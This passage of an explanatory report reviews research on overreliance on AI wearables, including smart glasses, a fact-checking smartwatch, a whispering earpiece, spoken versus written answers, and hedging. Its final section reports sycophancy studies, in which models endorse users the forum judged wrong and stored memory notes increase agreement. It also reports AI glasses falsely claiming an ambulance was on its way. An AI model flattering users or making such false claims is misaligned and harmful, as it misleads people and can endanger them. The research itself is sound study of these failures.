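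The mistakes had a lasting effect on trust. After the first task, people with the faulty assistant rated their trust in it at 2.63 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.51 for people with the accurate one. The two groups took part months apart, so the comparison is rough. But trust in the faulty assistant stayed low through two more tasks in which it made no mistakes. People who missed the earlier mistakes hardly changed their opinion. A wearable that makes obvious mistakes on its first day might therefore end up underused, which is a different problem from complacency.

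### Advice that looks like part of the room

Headsets make it easier than phones do to place advice directly on the object it concerns, which could make the advice more convincing. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), all 16 participants said they were generally sceptical of what chatbots such as ChatGPT wrote, but they weren't similarly sceptical of instructions shown in augmented reality, which they described as part of the physical task. This evidence comes from interviews, and the study also offers a simpler explanation, that the interface was plain and showed no sources, so people had little to question.

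Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, tested how placement affects behaviour. The 32 participants wore an Apple Vision Pro headset in a real two-floor building and had 20 seconds to choose among four imaginary coffee machines. The best machine was the one that would give them coffee soonest, assuming they walked one metre a second and each person in the queue took 15 seconds. For example, a machine 40 metres away with one person waiting (55 seconds) was a better choice than one 20 metres away with three people waiting (65 seconds).

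In half the trials, participants saw a flat floor plan with the machines and queues marked on it. In the others, they had an "X-ray" view that showed the machines and queues in their true positions behind the walls. Sometimes a simulated AI also highlighted one machine. In every eight suggestions, it picked the best machine five times, a mediocre one twice and the worst one once. Liu and colleagues gave one point for choosing the best machine, half a point for a mediocre one and nothing for the worst, so the AI's suggestions averaged 0.75 points.

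People followed more of the bad suggestions with the X-ray view than with the plan. The researchers had expected the X-ray view to help people judge the suggestions, because nobody would have to match a plan to the building around them. In interviews, participants said that distances were hard to judge, that machines could look closer than they were, and that a suggestion shown in the scene seemed more trustworthy.

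The scores suggest that difficulty was a large part of the problem. With the plan, the median score was 0.88, whether or not people had the AI. With the X-ray view, it was 0.66 without the AI and 0.70 with it. People did worse with the X-ray view even without advice, and they may have followed bad suggestions because they couldn't tell which machine was better. Anyone using the X-ray view who accepted every suggestion would have averaged 0.75, above the median. So these participants deferred at the wrong times, and deferring less overall wouldn't necessarily have helped.

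Both views appeared in the same headset, so the experiment shows that where advice is placed can change how people use it, but not that a headset is worse than a phone. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) reports a related experiment, summed up by its title, in which 57 students searched for objects with the help of imperfect visual cues in a HoloLens 2. None of these results easily applies to wearables without a display, such as pendants, earpieces and many of the glasses on sale, because those devices can't place anything in the scene.

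### A watch that vibrates at doubtful claims

*Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FactNudger, a fact-checking smartwatch from the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab, with a scene like this one. A man with a nut allergy is offered a chocolate bar, and a friend assures him that chocolate bars don't contain nuts. His watch vibrates and shows a message that many of them do. FactNudger's proactive assistance is meant to make people check more, so it tests the hopeful hypothesis about always-present AI.

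The user test was a Wizard-of-Oz study, so the watch wasn't listening and the researchers had scripted each vibration in advance. Thirty-four university staff and students watched two sets of eight short video clips on a laptop, one set with the watch and one without. Some clips made true claims, for example that wearing socks in bed increases blood flow to the feet. Others made false ones, for example that a man had built an electric car that runs on radio waves and never needs charging. Participants could pause, rewind or search the web at any time. The researchers made the watch 87.5% accurate, with either a false alarm or a missed falsehood in each set, and didn't tell participants this.

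With the watch, average belief in the false claims fell from 3.61 to 2.38 on a seven-point scale. Without it, the average was 3.92 after the videos. Belief in true claims rose by similar amounts in both conditions, so the watch didn't make people more skeptical of claims in general.

The wearable device made wearers doubt true claims that it flagged by mistake. Belief in those claims fell by about one point, while belief in other true claims rose by about one and a half. In a statistical model of all the ratings, a vibration lowered belief by 1.9 points, compared with 1.0 for the claim being false. These effects are hard to separate because most vibrations accompanied false claims. But the wearers' response to false alarms is a fairly clear case of overreliance on the device.

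The watch did less damage when it failed to vibrate during a false claim, because people's belief in the claim hardly changed. They apparently did not take silence as a sign that the claim was true, unlike the students in Skitka's cockpit study, who missed many events when their aid failed to announce them. One participant with a physics background noticed that the watch had not reacted to the claim about the radio-wave car. However, this result rests on 14 ratings from a session in which the watch was new to everyone. Some participants said they had begun waiting for a vibration before judging a claim, and that habit could make silence much more persuasive after a few months.

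### Did people really check twice as much?

In the study's other main result, participants averaged 10.5 checks with the watch and 5.3 without it. Gupta and colleagues counted pauses, rewinds, web searches and glances at the watch as checks. They included glances because participants knew the watch would display an explanation, so looking at it was a way to find out whether a claim was true.

That is reasonable for measuring how people check a video but less useful for measuring how they check an AI, since glancing at the watch means reading the AI's output, not comparing it with another source. The watch vibrated about four times in each set of clips, so if participants looked at it each time, those glances would account for most of the five extra checks. Participants also spent no more time on the videos with the watch than without it, which would be surprising if they had done many more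 web searches.

Some people may still have become more critical. One participant said a vibration contradicting a firm belief would annoy them enough to look the claim up elsewhere. Another said they had been "too trusting" of the vibrations. People could easily do both, looking a claim up when the watch contradicts their belief and accepting the vibration when they have no opinion.

The study compared a watch with no help. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't isolate the benefit of a wearable, and they think the findings might also apply to phones and desktop computers. A laptop pop-up with the same text could have changed people's beliefs just as much. In their statistical model, wearing the watch had no detectable effect on belief apart from the vibrations.

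### Wait, ignore or vibrate

The team has also built a version that listens. According to MIT Media Lab's *Feeling-the-Facts*, the watch and a companion phone transcribe a conversation, interpret each claim in context and search the web for evidence. The system then takes one of three actions.

It *waits* if it needs to hear more, for example when the speaker has stopped mid-sentence. It *ignores* claims that aren't worth an interruption, such as jokes or harmless mistakes. It *vibrates* only if credible evidence contradicts the claim and the mistake could have real consequences for the wearer's health, money or safety. The friend's remark about chocolate meets both conditions, but a wrong date for a film premiere probably wouldn't. After a vibration, the watch shows a short explanation and the phone lists the sources, so the wearer has some way to check the system's judgment.

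This rule misses more falsehoods in order to raise fewer false alarms. The user test supports that choice because false alarms did more harm than misses, though the evidence on misses is limited.

The researchers tested the working system on 125 real claims that fact-checkers had already assessed, and it gave the correct verdict 77% of the time. It also chose the right action in 40 of 50 difficult moments in conversation, including unfinished sentences, corrections, repeated claims and jokes. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 87.5% in the user test, but a system that misjudges nearly a quarter of claims is a good deal less reliable than the one whose effects the researchers measured.

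The working watch is also slower than the scripted one, which vibrated as soon as a false claim occurred. It vibrates an average of 3.5 seconds after the speaker finishes. By then the man with the allergy may have taken a bite, or the conversation may have moved on, leaving him unsure which remark set off the vibration. False claims are probably also less common in ordinary conversation than in the videos, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all vibrations. The team plans to test the full system in real conversations.

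### Two words in the ear

FactNudger reacts to what other people say, whereas LlamaPIE, a prototype from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, helps with what the wearer is about to say. Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (*LLAMAPIE*, 2025) designed it to follow a conversation and occasionally whisper one to three words, such as a name the wearer is struggling to remember.

Software first transcribes the conversation, labels the speakers and marks every half second of silence. At each mark, a small language model predicts whether the wearer needs help. If so, it activates a larger model, which also has a short written "memory" of details about the wearer and two relevant past events. The larger model produces a few words, or nothing if it predicts that no help is needed. Any words whispered to the wearer go back into both models' input, because otherwise the models tend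 to repeat the same help a moment later.

In 100 recordings of mock job interviews, the small model called for help 222 times and the larger one responded 101 times, so the second stage filtered out more than half of the calls. In artificial conversations with set moments for help, about three-quarters of the small model's triggers came at exactly the right turn, and at least 90% came within one turn of it. These figures don't measure whether the whispers were true.

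In the user study, 15 people read a passage about a technical subject or a fictional person for three to five minutes and then answered three questions about it in conversation. They did this without help, with LlamaPIE through bone-conduction headphones, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a web page. They had a new topic each time.

| Condition | Correct answers | Average time before answering |
|---|---|---|
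| No help | 37.0% | 3.3 s |
| LlamaPIE | 86.7% | 4.9 s |
| GPT-4o on a web page | 88.9% | 13.4 s |

The two assistants improved accuracy about equally, differing by one answer out of 45. LlamaPIE was much less disruptive, with an average disruption rating of 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the web page. Five of the participants also asked GPT-4o questions by voice and heard short answers through the headphones, but they still took 11.7 seconds to reply. LlamaPIE's speed therefore seems to come mostly from helping without being asked, with little added by wearing the device.

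The experiment measured the benefit of good whispers and included no deliberately wrong ones. Chen and colleagues did not measure trust or record whether participants checked what they heard. Participants would have scored well whether they carefully compared each whisper with their memory of the passage or repeated whatever they heard through the headphones.

There are reasons to worry about the second kind of behaviour. People using LlamaPIE took only 1.6 seconds longer to answer than they did without help, which left little time to hear and assess a suggestion. They were also in the middle of a conversation, where stopping to look something up would be awkward, and a two-word answer comes with no explanation or source. But they had just read the passage, and recognising a correct name is often easier than recalling it. A wearer who hears a whisper about something unfamiliar would lack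 that protection. Planting a few wrong whispers in the experiment would have shown whether having read the passage outweighs these problems.

### The same advice on two devices

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given people the same AI advice, including mistakes, on a worn device and on a phone or computer, and compared how often they followed the mistakes. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the overreliance at the juice mixer came from the headset and how much would have occurred with any assistant.

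The nearest precedent is a line of military simulations much older than language models. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared a helmet-mounted display with a handheld one for showing people where targets were. In these simulations, cues on the head-mounted display helped more than similar cues on a display that people had to look down at, though they also had a smaller drawback. A marker over a target is very different from a spoken answer about medicine, but the studies show that it is feasible to compare similar information on worn and handheld devices.

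LlamaPIE's comparison with a web page doesn't fill the gap, because the two conditions used different models and only one gave help unasked. There is no general shortage of research on wearables. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 papers on smart glasses, 103 of which had appeared since the start of 2024. Its listed search terms include "privacy", "usability" and "social acceptance", but not "trust" or "reliance". The survey could so have missed a relevant experiment, but the omission also suggests that overreliance has not been a central topic in the field.

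A suitable experiment could borrow Rejc's task. Every participant would follow the same 16 steps from the same prepared instructions, with the same three mistakes. Half would get the instructions on glasses and half on a phone in a stand. Everyone would have the correct manual on the same table. The researchers would record whether people followed each instruction and whether they checked the manual first.

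Researchers comparing phones with glasses would need to count correct instructions as well as wrong ones. Suppose (with invented numbers) that phone users follow 90% of the correct instructions and 40% of the wrong ones, while glasses users follow 95% and 50%. The glasses would increase overreliance, but over 13 correct and three wrong instructions, each wearer would follow an average of 0.65 more correct instructions and 0.3 more wrong ones than a phone user. Whether the glasses help overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on what people do when they reject the advice.

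The experiment should also vary speech and text separately from the device. Many glasses can only give answers aloud, whereas people usually read a chatbot's answers on their phones, so simply comparing the two would mix the effect of wearing the device with the effect of hearing an answer. Half the people in each group could hear the instructions through identical earphones while the other half read them.

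Having everyone use both devices would require fewer participants, but someone who caught a mistake on the phone would probably be suspicious of the glasses too. In Rejc's results, trust in the assistant fell after the early mistakes and did not recover. Testing each device on a separate group would avoid this problem, but if each person met one wrong instruction, the study would need about 390 people per device for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who followed it. Several wrong instructions per person would reduce that number somewhat, but 18 participants would still be far too few.

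Keeping the manual equally close isolates the effect of the device, but it removes one of the main reasons to expect a difference, which is that wearers may have to take out a phone to check. A second version could therefore leave people to find their own sources. It could also lend them the devices for a month beforehand, since almost none of Rejc's participants had used an augmented-reality assistant and a new device may get unusually close attention. Letting them ask unlimited questions could show whether people with glasses ask more often.

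## Are spoken answers checked less than written ones?

In the main experiments, people took part online and either listened to a voice assistant or read the same information on a screen. They were somewhat worse at spotting mistakes when listening, especially when the speech was long or when the written version was a plain encyclopedia page. Researchers have not made this comparison on a worn device, and there is very little data on whether listeners are also less likely to look an answer up elsewhere.

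### What changes when an answer is heard

Suppose the woman in the pharmacy hears that the cough medicine is fine with her tablets unless she takes them for blood pressure. On a phone screen, she could reread the word "unless". Through a loudspeaker by her ear, with a queue forming behind her, she hears it once. She could ask for a repeat, but *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) summarises research on listening which suggests that hearing something again may help less than rereading it.

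*Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) cites evidence that people remember more of a short paragraph when they hear it and more of a long passage when they read it. People also want spoken answers to be shorter than written ones. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people compared pairs of answers by reading or hearing them. Someone who read an answer with three facts about fish praised it for being interesting, while someone who heard it complained that the user had asked for only one. A company that designs its assistant around such preferences may well remove caveats as well as padding.

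Speech also hides the sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that even on a screen, users can easily confuse a summary with its source, because the same assistant may make a claim, name an authority for it and describe the evidence. But a screen can at least give users a source to open. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compares four ways of presenting sources in a chatbot: a collapsible list, cards that appear under the cursor, a list at the end of the answer and a sidebar. None of them would work on glasses without a display.

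People generally expect others in a conversation to be truthful, and a voice resembles a person, so a spoken answer could be more believable whether or not it is right. Even an attentive and sceptical listener who hears an answer only once may miss a contradiction. If the answer comes without sources, that should matter most afterwards, when the wearer decides whether to look anything up.

### Loud noises, so the wolf won't notice

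*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested some of these effects in two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people. Participants got short answers to general questions, such as how many bones the human body has. Some read the answers on an encyclopedia page, while others watched a recording of a chatbot typing them out or a video of a voice assistant speaking them. The content was the same in all three formats.

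Half the answers contained mistakes. Some of these answers contradicted themselves, so people could catch the mistakes without knowing the subject. For example, one advised anyone who meets a wolf to make loud noises to avoid being noticed.

In both experiments, people who listened to the answers found them more credible than people who read the encyclopedia page did, and they were worse at telling accurate answers from faulty ones. The effects were small to medium. After allowing for the other factors, the type of presentation accounted for about 11% of the variation in credibility ratings in the first experiment and 3% in the second. It accounted for about 3% and 2% of the variation in how well people told accurate answers from faulty ones.

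Someone choosing between glasses and a phone is usually choosing between a spoken and a written chatbot, so the comparison with an encyclopedia is not the most useful. The other comparisons gave less consistent results.

| Telling accurate answers from faulty ones | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice compared with encyclopedia page | Worse with voice | Worse with voice |
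| Voice compared with typing chatbot | Worse with voice | No clear difference |
| Typing chatbot compared with encyclopedia page | No clear difference | Worse with chatbot |

Anderl and colleagues think that listening and conversational presentation each do some harm. If so, a text chatbot does less harm than a voice assistant but more than a static page, and one experiment could easily miss either of these smaller differences. This is plausible, but it means the evidence against moving a chatbot from a phone screen to an earpiece is weaker than the evidence against replacing an encyclopedia with a voice assistant.

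A chatbot-like appearance alone doesn't seem to make text more credible. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), 606 people read text in an interface resembling ChatGPT, Wikipedia or a plain page, and their credibility ratings hardly differed. Brand names also made no difference in the second experiment by Anderl and colleagues. Their participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy in general than voice assistants or chatbots, but found individual answers more credible when a voice or chatbot delivered them. General distrust of voice assistants may therefore do little to make people doubt a particular spoken answer.

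In the first experiment, 44 of the 600 people recruited admitted checking facts online, and Anderl and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis. The rate of checking did not differ detectably between listeners and readers, but with about 15 such people per group on average, only a large difference would have shown up. The participants were also already online, so looking something up was easier for all of them than for someone using a wearable in the street.

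The question is hard to answer partly because checking is hard to measure in listeners. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search*, note that eye trackers have helped researchers study how people use search engines on screens, but that no equally effective instrument exists for audio. An eye tracker can show a reader going back over a suspicious sentence, but a listener who is thinking hard about the same sentence may look no different from someone who isn't listening.

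Detecting errors is also different from resisting a slant. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) combined search results with AI-generated podcasts on controversial topics, and the viewpoint of the material had no statistically detectable overall effect on how much people's attitudes changed. This is a reason not to assume that everything people hear changes their minds, though it doesn't show that listeners are hard to persuade.

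### Fifteen seconds or forty

González and colleagues asked people to accept or reject each answer instead of rating it. Each condition had 75 participants, who each got 40 questions that people had typed into Google, along with a computer system's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for rejecting an answer. The table shows the percentage of answers they correctly accepted or rejected, so guessing would give about 50%.

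| What came with the answer | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2 | – |
| A confidence score | 68.1 | – |
| A confidence score and a sentence of evidence | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| A confidence score and a paragraph of evidence | 70.4 | 77.6 |

Listeners judged answers as well as readers did when the answer came with one sentence of evidence, which made the spoken reply about 15 seconds long. They did about seven points worse when it came with a paragraph of evidence, which took 30 to 40 seconds to hear. Nearly 65% of listeners thought the paragraph was too long, while over 85% of readers thought the same paragraph was the right length. So speech made a long explanation harder to use, but it didn't make people worse at judging answers in general.

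People who heard only the answer did little better than guessing. This is worrying for wearables, which often give quick spoken replies without evidence. But González and colleagues did not test people reading the answer alone, and readers might have done just as badly. Adding the score and a sentence of evidence to a spoken answer improved accuracy by 18 points, while moving the paragraph from speech to text improved it by seven. The information an assistant includes in its answer may therefore matter more than whether people hear or read it.

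Evidence also misled people. Even with a supporting sentence, listeners accepted 34% of the wrong answers and readers 32%. Most of these mistakes involved evidence that sounded relevant but didn't answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system proposed Saint Anthony of Padua and supported this with a sentence about his birth name and religious order. Participants could not search the web, where they could have checked the answer in seconds.

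### "I am 37 percent confident"

Spoken confidence scores raised accuracy from 57.2% to 68.1%, but people who heard only an answer and a score still accepted 40% of the wrong answers. People also accepted an answer about Saint Anthony that began "I am 37 percent confident", even though they could expect to lose about four cents by accepting it if that figure was right.

Percentages sound odd in conversation, where people usually convey doubt through hesitation and tone. *Voicing Uncertainty* counts these among the cues that text lacks. About half of the people who heard bare answers and left useful comments wanted the voice to change with the system's certainty. A synthetic voice that sounds equally sure of everything may give a guess more authority than it deserves.

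Wording also affects trust in written answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which words such as "definitely" raised people's trust even in wrong answers, while words such as "might" lowered it. Expressions of doubt therefore need to be attached to the wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly those AI statements that were wrong, and people's acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct statements hardly changed.

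In real use, hedges have to be placed without knowing which statements are wrong. When the researchers placed them using the AI's own uncertainty, they hedged 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance, and acceptance of the correct ones fell from 87% to 49%. If equal numbers of people judged each statement, someone going through all 42 would have accepted about five fewer wrong statements and about five fewer correct ones. FactNudger's false alarms also made wearers doubt true claims.

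These results compare hedged and unhedged statements, not spoken and written ones. People might respond more strongly to a doubtful voice than to the word "possibly" on a screen, or they might miss a single hedging word when listening because they can't go back to it.

### The guide at the museum

Meta's *Everyday uses for AI glasses* promotes Ray-Ban Meta glasses as a tour guide. A traveller looks at a monument, asks about it and hears "history, fun facts and context". In an early test described in the Australian Financial Review's *Meta's smart glasses are becoming AI. We took them for a spin* (2024), a reviewer tried this on about two dozen paintings at San Francisco's Museum of Modern Art. The assistant could describe each picture and its materials, but it couldn't identify the artist or title. Meta said a later update had improved this, and the assistant then recognised the *Mona Lisa*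 and other famous works on the reviewer's computer screen.

The test is more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to how accurate the glasses are now, but it does show how much checking depends on where the wearer is. A museum visitor who hears no artist's name knows that something is missing, and if she hears the wrong name, there is usually a label beside the painting to correct it. A wrong date for a bridge is harder to catch, because there may be no plaque and the visitor has no reason to suspect a mistake. She may repeat the date to others, but that will seldom do much harm.

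The same voice can also give advice in an emergency. In November 2026 the Dutch regulator for privacy and AI, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a study of six pairs of AI camera glasses, two of which it tested extensively. During a simulated resuscitation, one pair repeatedly answered that an ambulance was already on its way, though nobody had called one, according to Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026). The danger, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026), is that the user may think there is no need to call 112, the emergency number.

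The regulator showed that the glasses could give a dangerous answer, but not how often they do so or how many wearers would believe it. Someone pressing on a patient's chest would find it hard to check, though, because her hands would be busy and the false answer would remove her main reason to reach for a phone.

### Checking without sight

The regulator also found that the glasses made mistakes when reading medicine leaflets. Unlike a sighted wearer, a blind wearer who doubts an answer can't check it by looking at the leaflet. The regulator advised consumers in general against buying the glasses. It acknowledged that they could be valuable to people with impaired sight or limited literacy, but stressed that these users also need them to be reliable.

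A blind wearer still has ways to catch a mistake. If the glasses identify a tin of soup as tomatoes, she may notice when she shakes it, or remember that she keeps tomatoes on another shelf. She can tell juice from milk by smell. She can also turn the package and ask again. If the answer changes, at least one was wrong, but the model may also repeat the same mistake. She can use a different app, or show the package to a sighted volunteer through a service such as Be My Eyes.

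These checks work for only some questions. She may be able to tell two medicine boxes apart by touch, but she usually can't find the dose printed in a leaflet that way, so she needs another reader, human or software. Calling a person takes time, means showing a stranger her prescription, and gives up some of the independence that makes the glasses worth having, since without them she might have to ask somebody to read every letter and label. A sensible wearer might accept the glasses' reading of a soup tin but call a helper about a dose.

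She would then depend on the glasses far more than a sighted tourist depends on an audio guide, but she might still be more careful than the tourist. Someone who hears several readings a day and can test some of them by hand has a good chance of learning where the device tends to fail.

### Reminders for people who forget

Memory problems also make checking hard, because a person's own memory is often the easiest independent source to check an answer against. In *Smart Glasses for Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment*, Burch, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 residents of a Baltimore apartment building who had memory complaints or cognitive impairment. All 26 were willing to wear glasses that helped with memory, and they most often chose spoken reminders as the best function. Fourteen of them then tried three commercial models for about 20 minutes each.

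They preferred hearing information to seeing it on the lens. Several found the one model with a display complicated or distracting, and one said of its flashing images, "I'd forget what to do." For these people, text that stays in view could make the device harder to use, even though such text is supposed to be easier to check.

The researchers didn't test how participants reacted to wrong answers. The tasks they tried suggest the risk would vary a lot from task to task. If the glasses give the wrong place for a purse, the wearer will find out when she looks there. If she asks whether she has taken her tablets and is wrongly told she hasn't, she may take them twice. A pill box with a compartment for each day would let her check without relying on her memory or the device. Other people could help too, but 24 of the 26 residents lived alone.

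Some participants were already careful. One was reluctant to let in "too much electronics" and preferred to exercise their own memory. Burch and colleagues want longer studies to find out whether help from glasses weakens unaided memory. Another participant had recently thought they were due for a medical procedure, phoned "just to be safe", and learned that nothing was planned that day. They hoped that glasses would prevent such embarrassing mistakes. A correct reminder would have prevented this one, but if the glasses had stored the wrong date, phoning would still have revealed the error.

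## Does constant personal context make AI more flattering?

In tests with typed conversations, stored information about the user made several language models more agreeable, some much more, while others hardly changed. There doesn't appear to be a published test of sycophancy on a wearable device, so the experimental evidence comes from chatbots.

### How training rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing. Developers then train it to be a useful assistant, partly with ratings from people who compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly with the preference model. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant scores better for agreeing, whether or not the user is right.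 This can happen without anyone intending it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) adds that most of these ratings capture short-term preferences, which may differ from what is good for people in the long run.

One test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) challenged models with a question such as "Are you sure?" after they had answered a factual question correctly (described in Jain, Park and colleagues, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025). The models often changed their answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

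Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined from one generation of models to the next but has not disappeared. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found that the average sycophancy score rose slightly, from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0, close to where it started. Comparable scores for newer models are hard to find.

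### An AI that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested how AI flattery affects people. It first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

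The Decoder gives an example from the study. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described it as unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This seems to be an average over three sets of questions, and it makes most sense as a gap of 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rate was zero because the researchers picked only posts that the forum had condemned. The 3,027 ordinary requests for advice give a fairer comparison. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of them, and the models' rate was 48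 points higher on the same reading.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that the forum had judged against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an AI that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticise what they did. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after an endorsing AI than after a critical one.

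| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

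People rated their trust in the endorsing AI 6% to 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". Warm wording made no detectable difference to how far the replies changed their judgement of the dispute. Nor did the label, although people said they trusted a human adviser more. So a device that sounds less friendly, or reminds its owner that it is a machine, may flatter just as effectively. (Nobody in these experiments heard a voice.)

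The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been right, and a person who had behaved well might deserve the reassurance. The experiments also measured intentions straight after a single session, so they don't show whether anyone later failed to apologise to a friend.

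### From a dinner conversation to the model's input

None of that needs a wearable, but an always-present device adds information about the user, which reaches the model through a memory system. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system extracts short notes, such as "the user is vegetarian", from each conversation and searches them before the model answers a question. Many chatbots seem to skip the search. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they usually add a fixed set of notes at the start of every conversation.

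The model then writes a reply that fits everything in its input. If the notes include the user's opinions, the reply can shift towards them. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemSyco-Bench* that this can happen even when the question doesn't mention them, and that one stored belief can affect many later answers.

Constant personal context makes flattery harder to notice. Someone who types "my colleague is a bully, was I wrong to shout at him?" can see that she has asked a loaded question. A wearer could ask the same thing in neutral words and get an equally slanted answer, because she called him a bully over dinner weeks earlier and her AI pendant picked it up. She may not remember saying it, and she never decided to tell the assistant.

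### Two weeks of a student's chats

Jain and colleagues tested whether this kind of context matters. Thirty-eight students in the United States used a study chatbot for two weeks, asking it an average of 90 of their usual chatbot questions. The researchers then gave five models ten disputes from the same Reddit forum, reworded so that any of the students could have written them. Each dispute ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and the forum had judged the original poster wrong in all ten. A model's answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

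Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short profile that software extracted from that history. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
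| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No detectable change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Given a profile of the user, Gemini found no fault with them in more than seven answers out of ten, up from about three without it. GPT 5.1 didn't measurably change. Whether personal context makes an assistant more flattering therefore depends a lot on which model the device uses, which the owner usually can't choose.

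Some of the increase in agreement did not come from the models mirroring the students, because conversations from an artificial dataset with no personal details also raised agreement by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the personal information. If so, a manufacturer could reduce the problem by changing a few sentences of instructions.

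The study found a different pattern for politics. Two models explained possible government policies, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having the chat history made no detectable difference overall. But the explanations matched a student's views better, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when the model had enough information to guess those views correctly. The models often declined to guess, since questions about coursework reveal little about how someone votes. A device that hears its owner react to the evening news would probably have more evidence of their political views.

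### What the notes leave out

For three of the five models, a short profile had a larger effect than a full chat history, even though the history contains far more about the person. Bensal and colleagues offer an explanation. They generated conversations between an assistant and a simulated user who expresses a mistaken view. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or notes extracted from it by one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how often the model adopted the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

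For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, this happened in 5.7% of moral dilemmas when the model had the full conversation. When it had notes from a memory system instead, the rate was 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8%. GPT-5.2's rate changed much less on scientific and medical questions, from 1.1% with the full conversation to at most 3.7% with notes.

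The problem seems to be that the notes recorded the user's opinion but left out the assistant's reply. When the researchers had the assistant correct the user's mistake instead of supporting it, later sycophancy with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, whose notes kept more of what the assistant had said, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the simulated user accepted the correction, Mem0's figure fell to 6.9%.

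The researchers also replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of about the same length that covered both speakers. Sycophancy on the moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate recall test. The 12.8% rate is still about twice the rate with the full conversation, but the drop shows that much of the increase came from how the software took notes, which designers can change.

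The type of personal context may explain why GPT-5.2 showed a large increase while the students' profiles had no effect on GPT 5.1. The profiles came from general chats unrelated to the disputes, whereas these notes contained the user's opinion on the matter in question. A wearer's notes would include both kinds of information.

Personal context can also skew answers to factual questions. Xiang and colleagues preceded factual questions with a user's mistaken memory, such as learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The share of answers that matched the mistake rose in all three models they tested, and in DeepSeek-V4-Flash it rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

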